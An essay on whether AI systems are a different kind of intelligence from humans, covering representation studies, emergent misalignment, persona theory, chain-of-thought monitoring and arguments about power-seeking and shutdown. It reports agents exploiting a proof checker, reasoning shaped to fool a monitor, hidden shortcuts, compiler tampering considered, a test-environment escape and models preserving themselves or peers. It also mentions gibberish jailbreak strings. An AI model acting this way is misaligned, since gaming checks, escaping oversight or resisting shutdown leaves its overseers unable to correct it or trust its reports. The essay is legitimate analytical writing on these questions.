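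In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on the evidence from neighbours. The agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be any other car, so both systems pick it. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. They conclude that the systems share broad categories but organize the details differently.

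Some of the similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on a different measure of similarity, untrained language models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Networks of the same design start out alike, and training made these less similar.

In October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues) argued that the studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. Two maps of a country can agree on which towns are neighbours but disagree on the distances. Koepke and colleagues' larger test was also stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. This explains at least part of the fall. The correction that removed convergence in the overall maps can do so because of how it treats the search for the best-matching layers. When Shi and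 colleagues compared fixed layers instead, some of the trend survived, and they regard convergence of the overall maps as an open question.

Most of these tests compare AI systems with each other. The systems have similar designs and learn from photos and text made by people, so similarities among them would not show that a brain is similar too. Huh and colleagues also point out that researchers often try to build humanlike systems, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. And even if two systems organize information in the same way, they may still use it differently to solve a problem.

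### A model trained on human choices

In a paper published in *Nature* in July 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tried to make a language model humanlike. They built the model, Centaur, by further training a version of Llama with 70 billion weights on text descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, which included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialized psychological theories did. Its predictions also remained accurate when the researchers changed the story around a task, and its internal states predicted brain scans better than the original Llama's did.

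The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied that predicting choices does not make something a model of the mind. They gave Centaur a test of short-term memory in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and it could repeat 256. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A, Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given to the original task. This suggests that it was relying on other patterns in the text.

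These are serious objections to Centaur as an account of how people think, but it is still useful. Psychologists can use a very good predictor to find out that a theory is missing something, and Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to improve a theory of how people choose between products. Centaur's success is in predicting what people choose, though, and the digit test showed that it had not picked up a limit on how they think.

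### Are the methods "irreducibly alien"?

Linguists had a similar argument in 2026 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald had written an article urging linguists to study language models, and 25 commentaries followed. Futrell and Mahowald's reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), sums up one objection as the view that what the models learn, and how they learn it, is "irreducibly alien".

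One critic, Philip Resnik, asked readers to imagine aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have ever written. If we could examine their brains, why would we expect the mechanisms there to correspond to ours? He also gave the example of sharks and dolphins, which both catch prey, though sharks find it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes.

Futrell and Mahowald argue that if dolphins were scientists, they would learn a great deal from studying sharks. Because sharks are different from dolphins, the dolphins could find out which parts of hunting any hunter needs and which are peculiar to dolphins. This is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't show that the models work as we do.

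Researchers disagree about how many ways there are to master language. If a task is hard enough, perhaps few methods work, and any system that succeeds will have to use something like ours. Huh and colleagues apply this reasoning to neural networks in general. Resnik doubts that it applies to language, because he thinks language breaks down into very different smaller problems, each of which a system could solve in its own way. Futrell and Mahowald think people handle sound, grammar and meaning together much more than this suggests, which would leave fewer possible methods.

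Some findings favour them. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained language models on altered versions of English with rules that no human language seems to have. The models had more difficulty learning every altered version than learning English, so they do not learn all patterns equally well. Other researchers have found that language models represent both the structure of a sentence and the order of its words, and that changing those representations changes what the models write.

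English questions can test whether a learner relies on word order or sentence structure. To turn "the boy who can swim is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb, "is", to the front and leaves "can" where it is. A learner who relied on word order might move "can" because it comes first, producing "can the boy who swim is tall?" Early neural networks learned the word-order rule. When researchers later trained language models on the same data with a different objective, the models learned the rule based on structure.

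### Failures that did not last

The early networks failed to learn grammar as people do because of one way of training them. Anyone who had tested only those networks might have concluded that no neural network could learn it that way.

A more dramatic case is ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the makers of ARC, which requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap at launch may not, then, have reflected a basic difference between human and artificial intelligence.

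The gap between Astra's two scores shows that some of the remaining failures had to do with the setup. But the higher score does not show that Astra explores as people do. Given the ConceptARC results, that would need a separate test.

Low scores in *ConceptARC at Scale* call for the same caution. Each puzzle has ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. This looks like a failure to grasp the rule, but Mondorf and colleagues did not report how people do on the new puzzles, and they tested only models with public weights. They also trained a much smaller network from scratch, which fully solved 2% of the puzzles with three training examples of each and 58% with 24. The network could learn the rules, though it needed more examples than a person presumably would, which is a real difference in learning.

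Differences in the pattern of errors that people and AI systems make are more likely to last than an inability to do a particular task. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that human and AI abilities may have different "shapes" even when their scores match. Its classic example is a picture with changes too small for a person to see, which can cause a vision network to misidentify what the picture shows.

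### Likeness at which level?

Even among language models, similar results often come from different steps. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences for which researchers had already collected people's guesses. One was "He hated bees and feared encountering a", which people completed with words such as "hive" and "swarm". The study examined the predictions of three small, older models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, at each layer.

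GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia all tended to give higher probabilities to the words that more people chose, with a correlation of up to 0.45. The final predictions of GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but the two models computed them differently. In Pythia the likely words gained probability gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa there was a sharp change near the end. If two language models can make such similar predictions in different ways, a model's agreement with people is weak evidence that it thinks as they do.

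The evidence that people and AI systems are alike is strongest at what Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves and what answers it gives. Models predict the words people expect, group many objects as people do, and respond to a shop's atmosphere in a direction similar to people's responses. Even at this level the match is incomplete, as the CogGym results on blame and common sense showed.

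The two-kinds argument is about the algorithmic level, where the evidence is mixed. Models and people seem to share some representations, at least of broad categories and sentence structure. The steps that use these representations differ in the few cases researchers have traced closely, such as Claude's addition, and probably in how models weigh price against quality. Chips and brain cells plainly differ at the implementation level, although Futrell and Mahowald point to striking parallels between vision networks and the brain's visual system. So the first step of the argument holds for some tasks, but no one has yet traced how a model decides something as complicated as whether to keep a promise.

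## Does knowing how a mind works help to predict what it will do?

People routinely predict what others will do without working out the mental steps behind it. Someone who lends a ladder to an honest neighbour expects to get it back, and studying neuroscience would not make the lender more confident. If behaviour is this easy to predict without examining the process that produces it, the second step of the two-kinds argument, that an AI system's process shapes how it treats people, may matter less than it seems to.

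### Three ways to predict a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, most fully in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. A person using the physical stance reasons from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. With the design stance, the person assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, and so expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, the person treats the thing as having beliefs and goals, works out what it ought to do given those, and predicts that it will do that.

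A chess computer shows why the third approach is useful. Predicting its next move from the voltages in its circuits would take impossibly long, and working through its program would be slow. But a player who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can see in a second that it will take an undefended queen. The player does not need to know which program the computer runs, because two computers with quite different programs would both take the queen.

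Predicting a system's behavior from the goals we attribute to it works when the system is good at achieving them and has only one sensible option. In a quiet chess position with ten reasonable moves, knowing that the computer wants to win helps very little, because its choice depends on the details of the program. If the program has a bug, the player has to go back to the design stance to predict the mistake. The player also needs to have the goal right, since a computer set to let beginners win may not take the queen. Usually the only evidence about a system's goals is its past behavior.

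### Six returned purchases

Suppose a shop tries out two programs that decide on refunds. One follows the rule that anything returned within 30 days gets a refund. The other stores past cases and copies the decision from the most similar one, which it finds by adding the difference in days to the difference in dollars and choosing the case with the smallest total. So far the programs have agreed on all six purchases they have handled.

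| Days since purchase | Price | Decision of both programs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $20 | Refund |
| 10 | $15 | Refund |
| 25 | $40 | Refund |
| 35 | $300 | Refuse |
| 50 | $250 | Refuse |
| 60 | $400 | Refuse |

A manager who read this record would conclude that both programs apply the 30-day policy. The programs would also agree on a $30 lamp returned after 12 days, because the closest stored case is the $15 purchase, at a distance of 2 + 15 = 17, which was refunded.

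Then a customer returns a $350 television after 10 days. The program with the rule gives a refund. The other program refuses, because the closest case is the $300 purchase returned after 35 days, at a distance of 75 (25 days plus 50 dollars), while the closest refund is 325 away.

The manager could not have predicted this from the record, because every expensive item had come back late. Knowing how the programs worked would have helped, as would testing them with an expensive item returned early, if the manager had thought of it. Knowing how something works matters most when predicting what it will do in situations its track record doesn't cover. It hardly matters for something like the lamp.

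Pachocki worries that as AI systems get smarter, they work with higher-level concepts and in surroundings that now include many other AI systems and are less and less like those they were trained in. He also wants them to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. How they behave when they believe no one is supervising them is particularly hard to record, because someone has to be watching to record it.

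A cashier who has been honest with small sums might not be honest with a large one. To predict what the cashier will do, an employer can also consider how other cashiers have handled large sums and what it is like to be tempted. This is reasonable because people resemble one another in many ways. If AI is a different kind of intelligence, we may not be able to use what we know about people to predict what an AI will do in situations where we haven't observed it.

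### Borrowing the human record anyway

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of people guessing where a language model would succeed. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, business, mathematics and reasoning puzzles.

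For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would get the other right. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, tells people nothing about the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would make people revise their estimates, and later used its predictions in place of people's judgments. It predicted that people would revise their estimates after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

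They then compared these expectations with the real answers of eight models. A model scored higher when people were confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. When both counted equally, OpenAI's GPT-4 came first with 0.569. It still led when the scoring assumed a person who would use a model only if at least 90% sure of it. At 99%, where a mistake counts far more than a missed opportunity, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model.

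Vafa and colleagues give an imaginary example of how a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who sees the second model handle multivariable calculus will trust it with all three subjects, as would be quite sensible with a person. If the questions are split equally among the subjects, the second model gets a third of them wrong. The first gets none wrong, because the user trusts it only with arithmetic.

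The gap at 99% is small, all eight models are now old, and the expectations were partly a computer's estimate of what people would think. I put more weight on the individual failures. One version of Llama worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also followed three football players as they swapped positions, but lost track of them in an almost identical question.

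A newer experiment, reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), concerns choices, which are closer to conduct. People with money at stake made decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, and also predicted what an AI system would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants tended to expect the AI to choose as they had, which misled them. Someone who had watched the AI make a few dozen such choices might predict much better without learning anything about how it works.

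### One model, a hundred agents

Even if we knew the process well, there would still be a lot we couldn't predict. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical problems. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and were told not to cheat and that cheating would be detected. In the first hour they solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and news of it spread through the agents' shared library.

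Of the 100 agents, 62 never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 that did, nine exploited it deliberately, five held back at first but exploited it after seeing others get ahead, and 24 refused. Some of the 24 reported the cheats and asked for the results to be thrown out. These agents had the same weights and instructions, so they behaved differently because of what each had read and done by then, along with some chance.

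This seems to count against the second step of the argument, but a full test would also compare different models. A process can shape conduct by making some behaviour more likely without determining it in every case, just as loading a die makes one number come up more often. If no agents running on another company's model had cheated in the same experiment, that would suggest the model mattered. Even then, the difference might come from how the companies trained their models rather than from a different way of thinking.

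### From insecure code to world domination

Training can also change a model's behavior in areas that nobody meant to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained on a narrow bad task, writing computer code with security holes, also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published the work. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how such models expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. It also describes a model that, after training on old-fashioned names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889.

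Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic explain both results with an idea that several earlier writers had proposed. A network that learns to predict human writing has to learn to write characters, because what a character says next depends on what that character wants and believes. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about who the Assistant is. For example, a person who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, and a person who uses Victorian names for birds is probably a Victorian.

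This explanation predicts that training on insecure code should do little damage to the character if the user openly asks for such code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of malice. When researchers tested this with essentially the same code, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

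Inside GPT-4o, a team led by Wang found a pattern of activity that grew stronger after the harmful training. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. In this case, some knowledge of the process did help to explain the model's behavior and even to control it.

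This knowledge helped only after the surprise, however. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (October 2026) says that researchers still can't reliably predict how a trained tendency will spread, and that they rely on rules of thumb from earlier experiments.

### Human characters on unhuman machinery

If the persona selection model is right, the two-kinds argument has a gap, because a network whose internal steps are strange can still behave in familiar ways. The steps can be as odd as Claude's way of adding 36 and 59, but they work out how a humanlike character would behave. The intentional stance would then suit the character even if it did not suit the network. Marks and colleagues recommend using it. For example, because Claude dislikes answering harmful questions, they would predict that it also dislikes the idea of being retrained to answer them.

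Such conduct need not be good. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognizable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and the stock of characters includes the murderous computers of science fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover. Its later training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips.

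Models also do things that no character would. Some have output that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Automated searches have found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with a harmful request, though gibberish would not make a human villain more willing to help. Marks and colleagues attribute these behaviors to the author rather than the character, just as an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a scientist who is wrong about it too.

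That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for the theory and unhuman behaviour is treated as a slip, little can count against it. The theory also does little to help the people affected by such behaviour. Someone with a grudge against a hospital could use the gibberish on its chatbot, and the chatbot's good character would be no protection. For cases like this we need the design stance, which requires some knowledge of the process.

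A deeper question is whether the network has aims apart from those of the Assistant character. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Marks and colleagues are unsure. In one of their experiments, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a simple problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message rather than write the Assistant's reply. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the model before its later training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. So the later training had given the model a preference that affected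 more than the Assistant's replies. That preference could come from the Assistant character or from the network itself.

### What hard training does to a character

Pachocki names persona selection as one of the methods developers use, but he argues that a well-chosen character may not last through further training on very hard objectives, since such training can teach a model motivated reasoning. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

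Some evidence supports him. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a study of models whose rewards conflicted with their stated values. The greater the conflict, the more the models' written reasoning consisted of excuses, and the better it fooled an automatic monitor. Schoen reasonably concludes that messy, jargon-filled reasoning is a better sign than well-phrased good intentions, because nothing has been shaping it to look good.

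Marks and colleagues concede part of the point. As AlphaZero showed, a system can become very good at pursuing a goal with no human character to draw on. They expect that much more training with rewards could add something like this to language models. Developers increased such training substantially in 2025, and they did not find that their theory predicted behaviour any less well, though they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement. If Pachocki is right, human psychology will be a better guide to a chatbot that has just been trained on human text than to an agent that has since been trained at length with rewards for breaking into computers.

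### Asking the model

When a mind's past behavior is no longer a guide and its character is in doubt, it would help to look directly at how it reaches its decisions. The easiest way is to ask it. Claude's false report that it had carried the 1 in an addition problem shows that such reports can be wrong, but not that they are always uninformative.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested language models' reports about their internal states by planting something for them to report. In one trial, he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the difference back while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model answered that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It said this before it had written anything from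 which it could have inferred the answer. With the best settings, this model and Claude Opus 4 passed such tests about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that they may have invented the details they added.

In another test, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he had also planted the pattern for "bread" in the network's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. The model was evidently consulting its own earlier state, not just making up a story. Its answer about what it had intended was still wrong, because he had altered that state.

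People misreport their own reasons as well. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. With a model, researchers can at least check its account against what went on inside it, as they did with the addition.

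### Reading what it writes as it works

Developers rely more on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning is useful as long as training doesn't reward the model for how it looks. Google analysed a case where training did put direct pressure on the written reasoning, in a small run separate from its production models.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the training process,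 the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning had made the model mention them less.

Google's rule is to avoid training against its monitors, but Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that reasoning may still come under indirect pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for accidentally training against its models' written reasoning several times, and credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding this. OpenAI's models seem quite willing to write down that they intend to misbehave.

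Pachocki nevertheless expects written reasoning to become less useful even at OpenAI. Models now mix it with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He hopes to add monitors that read the network's internal activity directly.

A line that Mowshowitz quotes from Gemini 4 Argon shows what a record of behavior alone would miss. The model was considering whether to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. It decided not to because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The record would show only that the model behaved well. A model that refrained because tampering was wrong would have left the same record, but the two would act differently if neither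 expected anyone to write about it.

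## Would an intelligence that did not evolve seek survival or power?

The best-known fear about AI is that a capable system would stop people from switching it off and gather power at their expense. Those who share this fear often disagree with those who reject it about where such a tendency would come from. It could come from evolution, as it does in animals, or from reasoning, if staying in operation helps a system achieve its other goals. A model could also learn it from the human writing it was trained to predict.

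### An instinct that AI never needed

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue from evolution against the fear that AI will try to dominate people. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because, among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals rise in the group and reproduce. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and it no more produces a wish to dominate than horns do. Animals try to survive because natural selection built that goal into their nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites LeCun and Zador, along with the psychologist Steven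 Pinker, as suspecting that this fear anthropomorphizes AI.

Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, because males and females of the same intelligent species can behave so differently. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight, because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though the males sometimes fight over them.

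This is a good argument about dominance but a weaker one about survival. A female elephant who never competes for rank will still run from a fire. Every animal in the comparison evolved and tries to stay alive, so the comparison can't show whether an intelligence that did not evolve would try to stay alive too.

The argument also rules out only evolution as a source of a drive for survival or power. A system might still seek to keep running because doing so would help it reach a goal that people chose. Zador and LeCun were confident that robots would "remain under our command" even in the worst case. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026 are a reason to doubt that, though breaking out of a test is not the same as seeking power.

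### A formula for having something to lose

The formula for agency that Solé and colleagues offer expresses how strongly a system's own choices affect its continued existence. It starts from viability, *V*, which measures how far a system is from an irreversible breakdown, such as running out of energy. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. For each policy, they add up viability over a period *T* and take the average over everything that might happen:

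*J*(π) = average of ∫₀ᵀ *V* d*t*

Agency is then |∂*J*/∂π|, the amount by which this total changes when the policy changes.

Suppose a bacterium earns one point of viability for each hour it is alive, over ten hours. If it swims towards food, it lives for all ten, and if it drifts, it dies after three, so its choice makes a difference of seven points. A chatbot's operators can still run it ten hours later whether it answers a question well or badly, so its choice makes no difference to its viability, and it scores very low on this measure.

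The formula measures how a system's choices affect its survival, not what the system is trying to do, so a low score does not show that the system has no tendency to preserve itself. The controller of a steam boiler might score high because one wrong setting would blow up both the boiler and the controller, but we would not say that it wants to live. The score can also change without any change to the system's weights. If a company gives an agent control of the servers it runs on, the agent's score rises because its choices now affect whether it continues to exist.

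### Almost any goal will do

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracted these "drives".

Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so a robot that reasons well about playing chess will try to stay plugged in. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) notes that roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine, which the chess robot has reason to prevent. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands the argument and explains it to friends, while adults at some of his lectures stood up red in the face and screamed.

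In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined this idea with his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Zador and LeCun also separate intelligence from goals, but Bostrom came to a much less comforting conclusion. Even if we can't guess a machine's final goals, he argued, we may be able to guess its instrumental goals, which it would seek because they help with almost any other aim. His list includes staying in operation, keeping its present goals and gaining resources. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined that an agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might turn the whole planet and everyone on it into computers.

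This reasoning doesn't depend on what the mind is made of or how it came about. A charity that keeps a reserve fund follows the same reasoning, since it can't help anyone if it goes bankrupt.

### Three chores and an off switch

Suppose a household robot can stay on and then wash the dishes, mow the lawn or play chess, or it can switch itself off. We know nothing about its goals, so we give each of the four outcomes a value at random, using the same method for each. Every outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value. Switching off is best one time in four, so staying on is best with probability 75%. If staying on keeps *k* outcomes open, the probability is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 50% when *k* is 1 and 99% when *k* is 99.

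The robot gains from staying on because it can choose its chore later, so it need not value being on for its own sake. If its owner picked the chore at random, staying on would be better only half the time, provided that high values are as likely as low ones.

Turner and colleagues proved a far more general result. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling it among the states, without assuming that the rewards are random. For example, if being off, washing dishes and mowing the lawn have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to arrange those numbers. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, so the other four favour staying on.

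The theorem also covers much more complicated worlds, for agents that maximize their average reward in the long run. If one set of long-run futures contains a copy of another set, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays on the final screen forever, while a living player can still reach thousands of different long-run futures. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though most ways of assigning them look nothing like the game's scoring.

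Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how good an agent's best reachable future is on average. If the values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome gets 1/2 on average, and an agent that can choose between two gets 2/3. This is a mild kind of power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that seek it would also accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they have not proved this, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking this kind of power takes power away from others.

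The theorem also applies only to agents that always choose perfectly, which trained systems rarely do. A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, considers a wider range of decision-makers, including some that choose at random and some that learn from experience.

### Nobody draws goals from a hat

These results depend on how one counts the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose the household robot's off switch sends it to a Dreamland with 97 ways of counting sheep. By the same rule as before, doing one of the three chores is best with probability 3/100, so a robot with random goals would almost certainly count sheep. If that prediction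 is right, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous robots harmless. But if a sensible robot would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, the prediction is wrong, and counting outcomes is a poor guide to the robot's behaviour.

The philosopher David Thorstad also objects that the values of a trained mind are not arbitrary. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If we swapped the values he puts on these two outcomes, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more possible sets of criminal values, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have one. He thinks the same is largely true of a capable AI system with reasonably good training.

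When training gives an AI the wrong goal, that goal still tends to reflect the training. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad is right that nobody should quote 75%, or any figure like it, as the chance that a real system will resist shutdown. But a goal doesn't have to be random to give a system a reason to avoid being shut down. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, and a model can't finish a task if it has been switched off. Developers can also reward models for accepting shutdown, and then the outcome depends on which training has the stronger effect in that situation.

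Even an agent with a reason to seek power may have better reasons not to. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone who argues that AI would disempower humanity has to show that nothing else it valued would stop it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. I think this is weak evidence of how a model would act, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently when it has tools and a difficult task.

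### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is sceptical for other reasons. He mentions that training might make a machine's desires predictable, but assumes for the sake of argument that they are random. He still finds most of Bostrom's list unsupported, because something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't trying to become one because he would rather have the time. Similarly, a machine that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first.

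He does find that a machine with random desires would lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many situations, and towards choices that lead to more choices. The household robot stays on for this last reason, but the same tendency can also lead a machine to risk its survival. Suppose a machine can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the plans available to it begin with a round of roulette, so a machine with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

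Gallow adds that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone choosing a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds it most plausible that an agent would keep its present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

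In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends more of Bostrom's claim. He argues that power is useful for most goals, on several definitions of power. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, if an agent has to choose between a large sum of money and a government's trust, which gives it more power depends on what it plans to do.

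The difficulty with the instrumental argument shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, because an option that let it bring about any outcome would be at least as good as the alternatives for almost any goal. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect an agent that books flights to seek power, and much more reason to expect it of an agent that could realistically take over, a case nobody can safely test.

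### What is there to preserve?

The instrumental argument applies to any mind with goals, but the ability to be copied changes what a mind has reason to preserve. A novelist who wants to finish a book has to stay alive, but an AI agent that wants a program finished can accept shutdown if another copy will take over the work. It would have more reason to object if its operators planned to delete every copy or retrain the model towards a different goal.

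AI systems score low on Solé and colleagues' formula because they are easy to copy. Being easy to copy should weaken any drive to keep one particular run going, but it does much less to weaken a drive to protect the weights or the goal itself.

### Learning to fear death from books

A language model could also pick up an attachment to survival, one of the animal drives Karpathy lists, from the human writing it was trained on. People have expressed their wish to live in prayers, war memoirs and letters to doctors.

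The training text also includes stories about machines. Zador and LeCun complain that science fiction treats it almost as a law of nature that an intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. Their examples are HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew, and Skynet, the defence system in *The Terminator*, which starts a nuclear war. They say such stories mislead people about AI, but a model trained on them also learns that AI characters fight back when someone tries to switch them off.

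If an AI learned a drive to survive from human writing, that drive would come indirectly from human evolution. A desire for power could come from the same source, since human writing is also full of ambition.

But imitation doesn't determine which attitude a model will take, because people have also written about soldiers who die for their comrades and patients who decline further treatment. If later training selects a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, developers could try to select one that is calm about shutdown. An imitated drive might also be shallow, so that a model writes a moving plea for its life but does nothing else to preserve itself.

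### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments from 2026 in which leading AI models acted to preserve themselves or other models, although nobody had asked them to.

None of these models evolved, so a survival instinct inherited through natural selection can't directly explain this behaviour, although companies' choices about which models to keep may work as a kind of selection. The models also behaved this way even though engineers can copy and restart them.

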